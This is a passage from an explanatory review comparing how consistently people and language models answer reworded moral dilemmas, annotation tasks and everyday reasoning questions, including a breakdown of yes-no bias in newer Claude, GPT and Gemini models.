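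The human figure includes disagreements between different annotators, which make people look less consistent than they are individually, but annotators could also remember an item, which would make them look more consistent. Subasic and colleagues also normalised the human scores to run from 0 to 1. If they did so by rescaling kappa from a range of −1 to 1, the 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. People would still score above the models' 0.40, but the gap would be 0.20 instead of 0.40.

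Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning of the instructions. For example, a dense reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Three reviewers rated how closely each pair of instructions described the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100. The annotators worked from the same instructions as the models, so these differences affected both groups. The models' agreement was higher for factual correctness (0.47) and for whether an answer followed from its evidence (0.69) than for qualities such as how interesting a reply was (0.39). None of the tasks required a moral judgment.

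People look much less consistent in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), a study of everyday reasoning that gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the stove when Ali turns on the stove, so the correct ending is that it gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the correct ending is that it gets colder. People and models usually got the first right and the second wrong.

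The right answer changes between these two scenarios, so they resemble control pairs more than frames. Other changes should not have affected the difficulty. People answered 64% of compass-direction questions correctly when the landmark was a distant place such as a city, but 58% when it was a nearby object such as a painting. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, was also weaker on the nearby objects. Across question types, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy.

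To check that people weren't just guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 participants and, later in the same session, asked them again about the questions they had got wrong. Participants tended to repeat their errors, and accuracy on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.60. The test doesn't give a repeat flip rate, because it did not repeat the questions people had answered correctly. Some participants may also have remembered their first answer. But the result makes it harder to dismiss people's failures as carelessness while treating the same failures in a model as proof that it can't reason.

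People and models have trouble with similar questions, but their error rates differ. People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for Gemma 4 12B, 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. The two stronger models matched the pattern of human errors less closely.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What people saw | What models saw | Statistic | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
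| Cheung and colleagues, yes-no bias | Reworded dilemmas; the abstract does not state whether each person saw one wording or both | Each wording separately | Average shift for both | Wording moves some models much further; how often individuals contradict themselves is unknown |
| Sauter and Schirmer | One version of each scenario | Each version in a separate session | Average shift for both | Shifts of similar size; the changes are morally relevant, so they don't measure inconsistency |
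| Saim and Jiang | Situations with added emotions | Each version separately | Reversed orderings for models, systematic shift for people | Larger average shifts in the smaller models; the 20% has no human equivalent |
| Subasic and colleagues | The same items under several instructions, with memory | The same instructions, without memory | Kappa for both | Rewording affects the models more, by an uncertain amount |
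| Studdiford and Lupyan | Short scenarios, some of them twice | The same scenarios | Accuracy for both | Similar patterns of error; the strongest models make fewer errors than people |

### Which findings carry over to newer models

The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now old, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on many of the same dilemmas. It asked each model, in fresh contexts, whether it approved of an act and whether it opposed it. It also varied whether the instructions listed "yes" or "no" first.

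Call the shift between the approving and opposing questions d₁ when "yes" comes first and d₂ when "no" comes first. Then

part due to the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

part due to the printed order = (d₁ − d₂) / 2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was 91 percentage points towards "no", and d₂, calculated from the published components, was 49. The word "no" therefore accounts for 70 points and the printed order for 21. The calculation was missing some of this model's answers. Haiku 4.5 had a shift of 74 points in the same direction, so the lean towards "no" did not end with the models of 2024.

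Not all newer models show this, though. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no shift, and Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's shift by 70 points. Nobody can therefore apply the range of 9.8 to 33.7 points to a current model without testing it, or assume that a later release will have a smaller bias.

A small shift can also be misleading, because a model that strongly favors one answer on every dilemma has little room to move, even if it would shift a lot on harder questions. GPT-5.4 mini's small shift is stronger evidence of consistency, because the model was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small shift is little evidence of how it would respond to less settled questions.

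The result can depend heavily on the test format, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna. Without reasoning, its answers shifted by only 8 points in the ordinary yes/no test. When the letters A and B stood for "yes" and "no", and the researcher balanced the letters and their order, it favoured the affirmative answer by 42 points, whichever question it was asked. But when the questions named opposite acts, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, this preference shrank to between 7 and 13 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people could not be upheld.

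Lack of a firm opinion probably doesn't explain most of the shift, although a respondent without one can reasonably say "no" both to approving and to opposing. When the models could state a decision in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of responses. Their tendency to answer "no" also fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced the words "yes" and "no".

The other studies give less guidance about newer systems. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than their predecessors, while newer open ones such as Llama and DeepSeek responded more. Subasic and colleagues tested rewording on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120B and a Qwen3 model. They argue that newer models have the same problem, but they checked GPT-5.1 by comparing its scores with GPT-4o's, which doesn't show how much GPT-5.1's own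 scores change when the instructions change.

The newer models that answered the approve and oppose questions have no matching human results. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* collected no new human answers and used people's earlier choices only as background. The 4.6-point human shift came from Reddit dilemmas with different questions, so it can't serve as the baseline for Sonnet 4.5's 91 points. A fair baseline would require people to answer the same pairs, with "yes" printed first for half of them.
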